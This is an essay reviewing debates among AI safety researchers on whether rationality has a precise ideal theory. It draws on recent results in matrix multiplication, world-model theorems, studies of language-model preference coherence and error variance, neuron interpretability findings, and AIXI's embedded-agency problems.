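A reader persuaded by Ngo's essay gave a more specific reason to doubt that there is a simple and efficient algorithm for intelligence: algorithms don't generally get simpler as they get better. The reader's examples were matrix multiplication, one of the most common operations in computing, and recognising handwritten digits, which neural networks do better than any program people have written by hand.

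A matrix is a table of numbers. The school method for multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns takes *n*³ multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The trick also works when the four entries are themselves matrices, so each doubling of *n* multiplies the work by seven instead of eight. For *n* = 1,024, which is ten doublings, Strassen's method takes 282 million multiplications and the school method takes 1.07 billion. The work in Strassen's method grows as about *n* to the power 2.81. Over the following decades, researchers used increasingly refined methods to bring the exponent down to about 2.371 by 2024 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Each improvement made the method more complicated.

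Kosoy replied that one of two things was probably true of matrix multiplication. The first possibility is that there is an algorithm that comes as close as we like to the best possible exponent, and a proof that nothing can beat that exponent, both simple enough for human mathematicians to find and understand. The second is that algorithms must get longer without limit as they approach the best exponent, and finding them is intractable, but there is an understandable proof of this. In either case we would understand how hard matrix multiplication is, and Kosoy expected us to understand intelligence in the same sense.

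When they had this exchange, most experts thought that the best exponent was 2. In autumn 2026 OpenAI's AI proved that it is exactly 9/4. The first half of the result, from October, is that exponents as close to 9/4 as we like are possible. The original proof did not construct the algorithms, but Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, soon gave an explicit recipe for them. Its basic step uses *c* multiplications of polynomials to get *c* + 1 complete products and the middle part of one more. It does this by encoding the inputs so that most terms cancel when we add up the results, which leaves a gap where the extra product fits. The user chooses *c*, and a larger *c* allows a lower exponent. Pass's formula gives these limits:

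| Choice of *c* | The recipe can reach any exponent above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 2.367 |
| 100 | 2.261 |
| 1,000 | 2.251 |

Setting *c* to 10 is enough to beat the 2024 record. The recipe hardly gets longer as *c* grows, so Kosoy's second possibility is false. The reader's rule also fails here, because the better method is simpler to describe than the ones it replaced. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, rewrote OpenAI's proof to work over every field, meaning any number system with the usual four operations. They describe one step as similar to the "laser method" behind the earlier records, but simpler. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, simplified the proof again.

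Nobody will use Pass's algorithm, though. Pass calls it "galactic" because the exponent shows only how the work grows with *n*, and the constant factor it leaves out is enormous. Kosoy had already said that the *n*³ method is good enough for most real purposes.

The second half of the result, from November, is that no algorithm can have an exponent below 9/4. Maier explains that multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes at least ½*n*^(9/4) multiplications or divisions for every *n* from 2 upwards, even if additions aren't counted. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, that is at least half a billion, compared with a trillion for the school method. The bound fits on one line, but OpenAI's proof is 111 pages long and relies on other new papers. Kosoy's first possibility is therefore mostly right. An AI found both halves of the answer, people have understood and reworked the first, and it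 isn't clear yet how simple they will find the second.

A simple bound doesn't guarantee a simple algorithm, and a simple algorithm may be useless in practice. A simple procedure can also produce a complicated program. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that in the handwriting example, a short training method finds the long list of numbers that makes up the network.

There could similarly be a short formula for the most that an agent with a given amount of computing power can achieve, even if every program that came close to that limit was extremely long. But researchers can't yet state such a bound, let alone prove it, because they don't agree on what counts as acting well for an agent that is part of its world. For matrix multiplication, everyone agrees on what the correct product is and how to count the steps.

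### The two groups of astronomers

In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) recalls often hearing colleagues express extreme confidence that the exponent was 2. It is a simple number, as they expected, but not 2.

The reader who defended realism with a story about the planets had this kind of mistake in mind. In the story, there are two groups of early astronomers. Group A thinks that the planets must follow a simple mathematical rule, and that since the circle is the simplest shape, they only need to measure the circles. Group B thinks that the world is too complicated for this, and that any rule will have exceptions. Group A is wrong about circles. It has to add epicycles, which are small circles that move along larger ones, and eventually has to give up circles altogether. But group A is the one that works out how the planets move, because group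 B has no reason to keep looking. On this view, AIXI could turn out to be wrong, as the circles were, and looking for an exact theory would still have been the right approach.

Ngo called the planets an easy case and also answered that astronomers could only watch them, not experiment on them. Investors who want to know what makes a startup succeed can make progress by trying things, as inventors and biologists do. Another reader gave the example of a famous jam experiment, which people often cite as proof that too much choice puts customers off. Supermarkets have run thousands of their own trials and found that the effect depends on the product, the shop and even the time of year.

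One reply to Ngo was that planetary motion seems easy to formalise only because somebody has done it. Another was that group A's approach worked very well for computation, which is closer to AI than either planets or jam. The second reply is better, since Turing's exact definition of a computer covers machines that had not been built when he wrote it. The story about the planets is weak evidence by itself, because the person telling it already knows that the search for mathematical laws succeeded. People have also looked for simple mathematical laws of history and of personality, and we rarely hear of anyone continuing their work.

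### From electromagnetism to liberalism

Demski thought momentum and fitness were poor choices for the two ends of the scale, because both belong to heavily mathematical theories. A clearer contrast with momentum would be the bystander effect from social psychology, in which people are less likely to help someone when others are present. The effect is real, but nothing like the Price equation describes it. Demski also doubted that "realism" was the right word for what the scale measures, because tables and chairs are real even though there is no precise mathematical theory of them.

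Filan's model for a theory of bounded rationality is electromagnetism, which is near the exact end. The force between two electric charges follows a short law, but it is about 80 times weaker in water than in empty space, and physicists have to measure that number or work it out from the structure of water. An agent's computing power might have a similar role in a theory of rationality, and Filan hoped for a way to specify it more precisely than "polynomial". Demski thought a theory that detailed would have to depend on the agent's hardware. AIXI's dependence on the choice of a universal computer also troubled Filan much more than it did Demski.

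Demski expected theories of agency to be more like population genetics. Its equations are exact, but they describe simplified populations in which, for example, generations never overlap and any two individuals are equally likely to mate. Biologists can make the models more realistic, though trying to include everything would be absurd.

When Demski asked what the alternative to realism would be, Filan suggested a world where theories of rationality could be only about as precise as theories of liberalism, or as explanations of why England had an industrial revolution before other countries. Demski rejected that view too. Filan thought electromagnetism was closer to population genetics than to a bare notion of fitness that nobody could calculate, and wasn't sure whether a theory of rationality would be more like electromagnetism or population genetics. Even so, both ended the exchange by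 saying they had a big disagreement about how "real" a theory of rationality should be. Filan expected this to come down to a medium-sized disagreement about how real rationality, or the best theory of it, actually is. Demski thought they might disagree less about what would follow if the anti-realists were right.

Ngo and Kosoy argued about what a theory of agency would be good for. Ngo said that mathematical models of evolution are true but don't help anyone build a better bird. Kosoy answered that they might help us build a better evolution, and that we would need models of birds to build a better bird. Kosoy preferred an analogy with cars, in which engineers who built them by trial and error, without chemistry or thermodynamics, might never notice a fault that made one car in a million explode, because it would be too rare to show up in tests.

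Another participant pointed out that a full account of how birds work would be extremely complicated, but that people built aircraft that fly faster and carry more than any bird without knowing most of it. An aircraft can also be simpler and more reliable than a bird. The example shows that a problem with a messy natural solution can also have a neat artificial one, though the participant did not claim that AI developers would be equally lucky.

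Aircraft designers have exact laws of motion but no single ideal aircraft, because gliders, fighter jets and helicopters are good at different things. Physics does define an ideal in some cases. An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300 can turn at most half of that heat into work, whatever its design. A crisp ideal theory for Emmy would need a result of that kind, which is a stronger requirement than Ngo's comparison with momentum implies.

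## How precise must a theory of rationality be to be useful?

Demski expected theories of agency to be about as exact as population genetics, and thought agent foundations research was worth doing anyway. In 2020 Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether the research was worthwhile. Shah agreed that there is more to learn about ideal agents, but doubted that anyone would learn it in time to affect real AI systems. Shah thought the best argument against this doubt was realism about rationality, since an exact theory might lead directly to a design for AGI. Demski was also pessimistic about the timing, but even more pessimistic about making AI safe without such a theory, and so worked on the assumption that it would arrive in time. They still disagreed about how much anyone could do with an inexact theory.

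### Abstractions that leak

Shah's argument starts from how people build complicated things. An abstraction lets someone use a component without thinking about what is inside it. A programmer who writes x + y in Python can rely on getting the sum. In C, the result can be wrong if the sum is too big for the space the computer has set aside, so the programmer has to remember how computers store numbers. Programmers call an abstraction "leaky" when they can't ignore details like this. Leaks are especially troublesome for a group, because the people who make a component have to explain every exception to the people who use it.

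A search engine is built on many layers of abstraction. Engineers combine logic gates (circuits that compute simple functions such as "and" and "or") into a processor, which follows coded instructions. Programmers write the search engine in programming languages, which other programs translate into those instructions. Nobody could have built a search engine without logic gates, but it would be very hard to explain how one works in terms of gates alone. The programmers can ignore the gates because gates do almost exactly what the theory of gates predicts.

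Rough theories can also be useful. Anyone who understands natural selection can see why overusing antibiotics produces resistant bacteria, and can explain it in a sentence. Shah thought rough theories support conclusions like this one, which is one level above the theory, but rarely conclusions two levels above it.

An example with invented numbers shows why the second level is so much harder. Suppose a machine needs 20 parts, a bigger machine needs 20 of those machines, and a third needs 20 of the bigger ones. Parts fail independently, and a single failed part breaks the whole machine.

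| Chance that a part fails | First level works | Second level works | Third level works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 1.8% | Practically never |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.998% | 99.96% | 99.2% |

With the worse parts, the first machine is still useful, but it is hopeless to build anything out of it.

Shah put real AGI systems at least two levels above MIRI's theories. Researchers would have to use the theories to change how they do machine learning, and the new kind of machine learning would then have to produce safe AGI. These steps aren't quite layers of abstraction, but Shah thought the same principle applied. Shah was more hopeful about equally imprecise work on the safety of machine learning itself, because that is only one level away from real AGI systems. Shah and Demski agreed that the crux was whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough to support a stack of abstractions.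 Shah guessed, with weak confidence, that it couldn't.

### Can the higher levels tolerate errors?

Filan offered some counterexamples. Theories of management are far from exact, but advice based on them seems to make companies in developing countries more productive. The founders of the United States used theories of liberty to design a government that has lasted. Shah answered that these were impressive cases of building one level up. But it is hard to say how many levels there are between a theory of liberty and a working government, and Shah's argument depends on being able to count them.

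Filan had a better reply, which was that a computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail, because its designers allowed for a certain number of failures. Similarly, economists can have a good model of a market even if individual buyers make mistakes, as long as the mistakes are uncorrelated. So a theory that comes with error bars could support higher levels even if it is sometimes wrong.

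Suppose the engineers of the invented machines install three copies of every component, at every level, and go with the majority. Even with parts that fail 1% of the time, the first level works 99.4% of the time, the second 99.8% and the third 99.97%. The machines get more reliable at each level instead of less. But this works only if the copies fail independently. If a theory of agency were wrong about all agents in the same way, three copies would fail together and the extra two wouldn't help.

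Shah agreed that error bars would help, but would have been surprised if a theory of embedded agents came with tight ones. Theories meant to predict how well neural networks handle new data gave bounds too loose to be useful, except in special cases that left out deep learning's main successes. Filan thought most of the steps between MIRI's theories and a working system, such as numerical software and hardware, were unproblematic, with the exception of machine learning. Shah replied that machine learning was basically the only step worth worrying about.

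One commenter on *Plausible cases for HRAD work* sided with Filan. They argued that economists get more out of a model of perfectly rational people, which they know is wrong, than out of more realistic psychology, because they can begin to estimate how wrong the simple model is. If this is right, a theory of agency can be useful even if its errors are large, as long as its users know roughly how large. Nobody has shown how to estimate those errors for embedded agents.

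### Would a theory as rough as evolution be enough?

Demski compared agent foundations researchers to people telling biologists they should want to invent the theory of evolution, because animals have so much in common that needs explaining. Shah answered that to learn how antidepressants work, we should study what happens when an animal takes one rather than what makes animals evolutionarily fit.

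Ben Pace, another participant, thought this understated the usefulness of evolutionary theory. Pace compared a doctor before Darwin to someone trying to improve an enormous program with strange outputs, and discovering natural selection to learning who wrote the program, how and why. Shah agreed that natural selection had been important in medicine, but credited the precise mathematics that came with it, along with genetics. Demski pointed out that biologists had built further theory on fitness, such as kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. Demski also thought evolution has few everyday uses mainly because it is slow, and that we would need to understand it very well if we were sending ships to seed other planets with life over geological time.

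Shah conceded that a rough theory can help when people need to get everything right the first time. Even without understanding evolution, doctors would probably have discovered the danger of overusing antibiotics, Shah said, but it would have taken longer and more people would have died. If AI made a sudden jump and we had to solve every safety problem beforehand, relying on experiments would look worse, though Shah still wasn't convinced that MIRI's approach would be right. The value of a rough theory therefore depends partly on how suddenly AI advances, which has nothing to do with realism.

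Demski's other argument came from computer security. We can be confident that a system is secure without being able to predict everything about it, if the argument for its security uses only a few assumptions and each is very likely. For example, if a safe has a random 12-digit code and its lock accepts one guess per second, trying every code would take more than 30,000 years. We can know this without a theory of how burglars think.

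Shah replied that the assumptions have to be about the system people build. For the safe, we can open the lock and check that it limits the guesses. For an AGI, one assumption might be that a trained neural network has the goal its developers intended, which we can't easily check. That assumption is at least one level above a theory of ideal agents, so if the theory is rough, we can't be confident in the assumption. The reply is convincing for systems that come out of a training process nobody fully understands, but it would be weaker for an agent that people had designed part by part from the theory.

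### A theory of what is possible

Kosoy expected a theory of agents to classify them by their general properties, not to predict exactly what they will do. It would help AI engineers in the way that complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, helps people who design algorithms. For example, any program that sorts a million items by comparing them two at a time needs about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Programmers can't use this fact to write a good sorting program, but they can use it to decide when to stop looking for one that needs far fewer comparisons.

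Complexity theory gives other hints too. If a problem takes exponential time, we can expect to solve only small inputs or special cases. We know that adding processors will help a lot with some problems, and that we can at least check a proposed solution quickly for others. Kosoy wanted a theory of alignment to help AI safety the way complexity theory helps cryptography. Cryptographers can prove that a protocol is secure under certain assumptions, and engineers then have to make sure the assumptions hold in the real system.

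Kosoy gave a reason not to ask for exact predictions of an optimiser's output. An optimiser turns computing power into good solutions. If your prediction of its output is accurate enough to be about as good a solution, you have solved the problem yourself. You must then have used a similar method with similar computing power, a worse method with more, or a better method with less. So unless the problem is easy, your predictor either is a powerful optimiser too or needs an enormous amount of computing power. Kosoy suspected that a mathematical law lies behind this, but did not claim to know how to state it.

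Kosoy had first made the stronger, nearly tautological claim that nobody can accurately predict an agent without running it. Another participant called this "manifestly false". We often don't need to run a program forever to tell that it will never stop, and we can work out what a program for the Fibonacci numbers will do just by reading it. The simplest recursive program takes more than 25 billion steps to find the fiftieth Fibonacci number, but a person can find it with 48 additions, because each number is the sum of the two before it.

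Kosoy answered that this works only in special cases. The objection refutes the strong claim but is consistent with the later argument, because the person with 48 additions is using a better method. Kosoy also did not deny that we can predict some things about a powerful optimiser. For example, you can predict that a chess program much better than you will beat you, even though you can't predict its moves. Kosoy hoped to prove that future AGI algorithms have certain safety properties, which is a prediction of this kind.

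In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. This removed the support for many results about how hard other problems are, though the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that those results could still be true. The practical advice hasn't changed much. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

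Kosoy's analogy still holds, but some of complexity theory is unproved. The limit on sorting and the links between problems are theorems, while the Exponential Time Hypothesis was always a guess. Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), discusses 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Researchers had proved that either all of a group of 15 to 20 problems can be solved in substantially fewer than *n*² steps or none can. Most experts expected that none could, until Anthropic found an algorithm for 3SUM that takes about *n* to the power 1.9992. Because the problems are linked, all of them can now be solved in substantially fewer than *n*² steps. A theory of agents could likewise be useful even if some of its conjectures failed. But a safety guarantee that relied on an unproved conjecture might suddenly be lost, which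 would be much worse if an AGI were already running.

### Three cases for the research

In *Plausible cases for HRAD work*, Issa Rice tried to pin down what people disagreed about by describing three possible "worlds". In each, MIRI's supporters have a different reason for making research on agent design the top priority in technical AI safety. Rice calls a theory "precise" if people can build at least two levels above it.

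| World | What the research needs to produce | What a critic can deny |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less confusion about how reasoning works, even without a precise theory | That an imprecise theory would help to align AI |
| 2 | A theory precise enough to build an agent from the ground up | That there is such a theory, or that it would help |
| 3 | A theory precise enough to predict what any given agent will do | That there is such a theory |

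In world 2 we need to understand only one agent, which we can design to be easy to understand. In world 3 we have to understand whatever agent somebody else has built. Rice combined the three cases into one formula:

$$A \text{ and } \big(B \text{ or } (C \text{ and } D) \text{ or } E\big)$$

- *A*: working directly on the safety of machine learning is not promising.
- *B*: even an imprecise theory of rationality helps to align AI.
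- *C*: researchers can find a precise theory of rationality.
- *D*: they can use that theory to align AI.
- *E*: researchers can find a precise theory that predicts any agent.

Realism about rationality bears mainly on *C* and *E*. Someone who accepts *A* and *B* can therefore support the research without being a realist, as Demski did. Shah denied both *B* and *C*, so it makes sense that Shah saw realism as the best argument for the research. But realism alone doesn't justify the research, because *D* could still be false. Daniel Dewey, another critic, made this objection, noting that AIXI is exact but doesn't seem to have helped with real AI systems.

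Rice mostly doubted that MIRI's researchers were relying on *E*. If Kosoy is right about optimisers, no theory could give exact predictions for powerful agents with little computation, so *E* is plausible only if rough predictions are enough. There is more evidence that the researchers had *B* in mind. Rice quotes Yudkowsky's view that the ideas people can use in a real AI will probably have cores simple enough to explain in three paragraphs, and that the complicated parts won't carry over.

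Another commenter on Rice's post gave a reason to prioritize agent foundations that doesn't fit any of the worlds. The commenter argued that ordinary AI researchers will do some of the work that safe AGI requires, because they need it anyway. Agent foundations could be the top priority if it is part of the remaining work, people can start on it now, and it is unlikely to speed up AGI. The research would have to supply something necessary that others won't, but that need not be an exact theory of rationality.

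The formula also leaves out how to find an imprecise theory. Ngo's call for more cognitive science and less mathematics was compatible with *B*, so anyone who relies on *B* to defend MIRI's research must answer it. One commenter suggested that using mathematics to understand reasoning is likely to improve our informal descriptions of it too, and to show where we use the wrong concepts.

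## Does the messiness of brains and neural networks count against an ideal theory?

In 2018 Ngo doubted that intelligence has a simple theory, partly because the intelligent systems we can examine are messy. Ngo said this about human and animal minds, about our concepts and inferences, and about neural networks, then the closest replica of intelligence. Ngo admitted that human intelligence copes with many situations evolution never prepared it for, which is some evidence for realism. But an animal can also thrive in a new environment, and that doesn't give us a formula for fitness.

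A full description of one messy mind would be long, but Kosoy argued that a short law could still cover minds in general. Nobody can track every molecule in a balloon, but a one-line equation relates the air's pressure, volume and temperature. Neural networks have laws like this too. As Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) note in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a language model's error in predicting text falls roughly as a fixed power of its size. If the exponent were 0.1, for example, each doubling in size would cut the error by about 7%. But a law like this describes how well networks of a given size perform, not how the best possible reasoner would reason.

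The dispute about ideal agency is over whether there is a well-defined limit to how good a reasoner can be. Evidence about real systems could support the claim that they have a simple structure, or that they become more coherent as they become more capable, but neither claim would establish that such a limit exists.

### What a general agent has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved an exact result about agents of any design. The agent acts in a world with finitely many states, where each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. It always sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of up to *n* steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance,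 so δ is a kind of failure rate.

The theorem is that anyone who knows how such an agent would act for each goal can work out how its world behaves. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, the estimate P̂ satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between two options. Imagine a lever that sometimes drops a coin. We tell the agent to pull it 100 times and get either at most 30 coins or more than 30, and its first move must commit it to one of these. A competent agent will choose the more likely one. We then repeat this with other numbers in place of 30. If the agent chooses "more than" for every number up to 39 and "at most" from 40 onwards, the chance of a coin on each pull must be about 40%.

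If the failure rate is 10% and *P* is one half, the estimate is within 7.5 percentage points of the truth for goals with 101 steps, and within 0.75 points for goals with 10,001 steps. For a rare event, with *P* at one in a thousand, the permitted error at 101 steps is almost five times *P*, so the agent may have learned nothing about that event. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals all end with its next move doesn't need a model of the world.

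They tested a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to worlds the agent can't fully observe and to less general agents.

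The theorem is good evidence that general agents have some structure in common, however messy they are in other ways. It assumes only that the agent is competent, not that it is rational. But the shared structure need not be simple, because a model of a complicated world is itself complicated. Richens and colleagues also point out that the agent might not use its model to plan, since they proved only that its behaviour encodes one.

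The theorem can't show whether there is an ideal for embedded agents, because it takes the best possible chance of success as given. That chance is a definite number here because the agent is outside its world, as AIXI is, but nobody has defined it for an embedded agent like Emmy.

### Do more capable models have more coherent preferences?

If someone's preferences are coherent, we can describe them with a utility function, which gives higher numbers to outcomes they prefer. No utility function can describe the preferences of someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles like this in 23 language models by asking them to choose between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property.

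The largest models produced a cycle in less than 1% of sets of three outcomes, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce one in a quarter of them. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models' answers matched their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

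These choices had no consequences for the models. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models chose between two tasks and then started work on the one they chose. When the tasks were questions from the website Quora, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 (−1 would be a perfect straight-line fall). But some models tend to choose the option in a certain position, whatever it says, and this can create cycles. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60. For a set of professional tasks, leaving out the biased models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

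Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because a model that chooses by position is incoherent whatever the reason. This is fair, but some of the trend may then come just from better models no longer choosing by position.

Avoiding cycles is also a fairly low standard, because it only requires the outcomes to be in a consistent order. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models are also consistent about how much more one option is worth than another. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked how much that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If a model answers $500 for one flight and $420 for another, it should also say that the second ticket would have to be $80 cheaper than the first for the person to like both deals equally. The models' answers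 to the two kinds of question disagreed by large amounts, even after averaging over many attempts, so no single utility function could fit them. But these were judgments about someone else's preferences, and a model could be bad at them and still have consistent preferences of its own.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, raise a more serious objection. They first confirmed that seven models ranked outcomes coherently, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of choices not used to derive them. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. Entries written for high-ranked outcomes beat entries for low-ranked ones only 51.2% of the time, about what we would expect by chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and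 task showed a reliable improvement.

The prospect of an outcome they had ranked highly didn't get the models to do better work, even though they were capable of it. When Zhou and Ackerman added an appeal to try hard, the work got reliably better in 25 of the 28 combinations.

Everything AIXI does follows from the reward it expects. The models' rankings, by contrast, seem to describe how they answer a certain type of question, and may be a poor guide to what else they will do. Results depend on the method in other studies too. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty describe their actions much better than the preferences they state. Khan (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, showed how narrow experiments can give an incomplete picture of a model's cultural values. So there is good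 evidence that more capable models rank outcomes more consistently, but much less evidence that they are becoming agents that pursue the outcomes they rank highest.

### Do errors become more random?

Hägele and colleagues studied a different kind of incoherence, which is whether a model that gets something wrong gets it wrong in the same way each time. They divided a model's error into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its answers scatter around their average:

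$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Here is how it works for three thermometers in a room at 20 degrees:

| Readings | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 23 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 21 or 25, equally often | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| 20 or 22, equally often | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

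The last thermometer is the best of the three and also the most incoherent. It has less bias and less variance than the second, but variance makes up a larger share of its error.

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Hard questions take longer, but difficulty doesn't fully explain this pattern, because when the researchers split the answers to each science question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer half was much more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

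The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, but the second trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but as the networks got larger, their bias shrank much faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the goal faster than they learned to pursue it steadily.

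This counts against the idea that capability always brings coherence, at least on long and difficult tasks. But it is compatible with the results on preferences, because a model could rank 500 outcomes without a cycle and still make random mistakes in a long calculation. The larger models also made fewer errors overall. All the commercial models in the study date from 2025, so we don't know whether the trend continues in much more capable ones.

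Hägele and colleagues suggest that we should expect an AI to be incoherent unless people put a lot of effort into training it to optimise a fixed goal, because only a vanishingly small fraction of the ways a system could change over time amount to doing so. If they are right, real AI systems may stay far from any ideal. But that doesn't count against the ideal, since an ideal can be rare among the possibilities, as perfect strategies are in chess.

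They also found that averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, as statistical theory predicts, but didn't change the bias. The average of 32 answers has about a thirty-second of the variance of one. This is another simple law about a messy system, and it has a well-defined limit, since averaging more and more answers would eventually remove all the variance. But the bias would remain, so the limit can be a wrong answer, just as the average of the second thermometer's readings settles at 23 degrees when the room is at 20.

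### Neurons that make sense

Ngo's premise about neural networks may be wrong. Each neuron in a network outputs a number that is large when certain patterns are present in the input. Researchers had long thought that many neurons respond to unrelated things. A famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a network has more concepts than neurons, so it has to use each neuron for several.

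In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the apparent messiness of neural networks was mostly a misreading. Counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these outputs in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could make sense of only about 1.7% of a model's neurons.

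Cammarata thinks that many neurons that seem to have several jobs started with one job, which then grew. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what we count as one job.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested a related model from the same family. For each piece of text, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron outputs they studied, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, which another model could use to distinguish passages a neuron would respond to from random text with 95% accuracy. But they found that some individual neurons do have unrelated functions.

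In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at both what activates a model's neurons and what those neurons add to its output. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the Gospel of John and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, and adds the name "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

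A model can still use hundreds of thousands of these neurons at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token (a word or part of a word) to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody can follow that many neurons by reading their descriptions one at a time. inneratom-ai has not yet tested Cammarata's figure of 90%.

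These findings are the best evidence so far that neural networks have a fairly simple structure, at least at the level of single neurons. They support Filan's belief that real agents are orderly inside, but they don't show that the network as a whole reasons well. Every logic gate in a computer has a simple function, and the computer can still run a program that plays chess badly. Similarly, a network could have many neurons that each apply a clearly defined but bad rule of thumb.

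Knowing the parts may not even be enough to predict the whole. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one of the original hopes for interpretability research was to anticipate harmful behaviour in untested situations. A label for what a neuron does on ordinary text is only of limited help with that.

### Could measurements ever reveal a limit?

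The most suggestive evidence for an ideal theory would be capable minds reasoning more and more alike, however people had built and trained them. We might then suspect that they were all approaching the same thing. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar preferences, but they suspect this is because developers train them on much of the same text. Wang and colleagues found strong agreement between models about which questions to answer and weaker agreement about which professional tasks to do. They couldn't test where the preferences came from, because they had no access to versions of the models from before the final stages of training.

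Convergence would matter if models with different goals and training came to learn and choose in similar ways. Similar preferences are not the relevant kind of convergence, because an ideal decision theory takes an agent's goals as given. There are more than 10^1134 ways to rank 500 outcomes from best to worst. None of these rankings contains a cycle, so a model with perfectly coherent preferences could have any of them.

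Even that would be indirect evidence. Chess programs have improved for decades, but their record of wins would look much the same whether or not a perfect way to play existed. We know one exists from the rules of the game, not from any program's results. To show that there is a best way for Emmy to act, someone would likewise need a definition of "best" and a proof.

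## Which parts of AIXI's optimality fail when the agent is inside the world?

AIXI is provably the best agent, where "best" means having the highest expected reward averaged over AIXI's hypotheses. But the significance of this result depends on three assumptions, and none of them is true of Emmy.

AIXI must treat outcomes as a function of its actions, so that it can compare what would happen under every policy, including those it won't follow. The true environment must be among its hypotheses (realizability), or its average performance across them may have little to do with how well it actually does. The environment must also be unable to overwrite the agent's policy, because when AIXI calculates the value of a plan for its whole life, it assumes it will still choose its own actions at the end.

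If one of these assumptions is false, we lose a guarantee, but the agent may still do well. Showing that it does badly takes a separate argument, and only some of the arguments people have offered are proofs.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and cares only about money. AIXI's environment programs take an action as input, so it can try both actions and see that taking the ten pays more. But Emmy's model of the world includes Emmy, so she may be able to work out what she will do before she compares the options.

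As Demski and Garrabrant point out, this is hard to avoid for a standard Bayesian reasoner, who gives probability 1 to every logical truth. If such a reasoner knows its own source code, it knows its own action. Say it knows that it will take the five. To find out what the ten is worth, it calculates

$$P(\text{get } \$10 \mid \text{take the ten}) = \frac{P(\text{take the ten and get } \$10)}{P(\text{take the ten})} = \frac{0}{0}$$

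and has no number to compare with the five.

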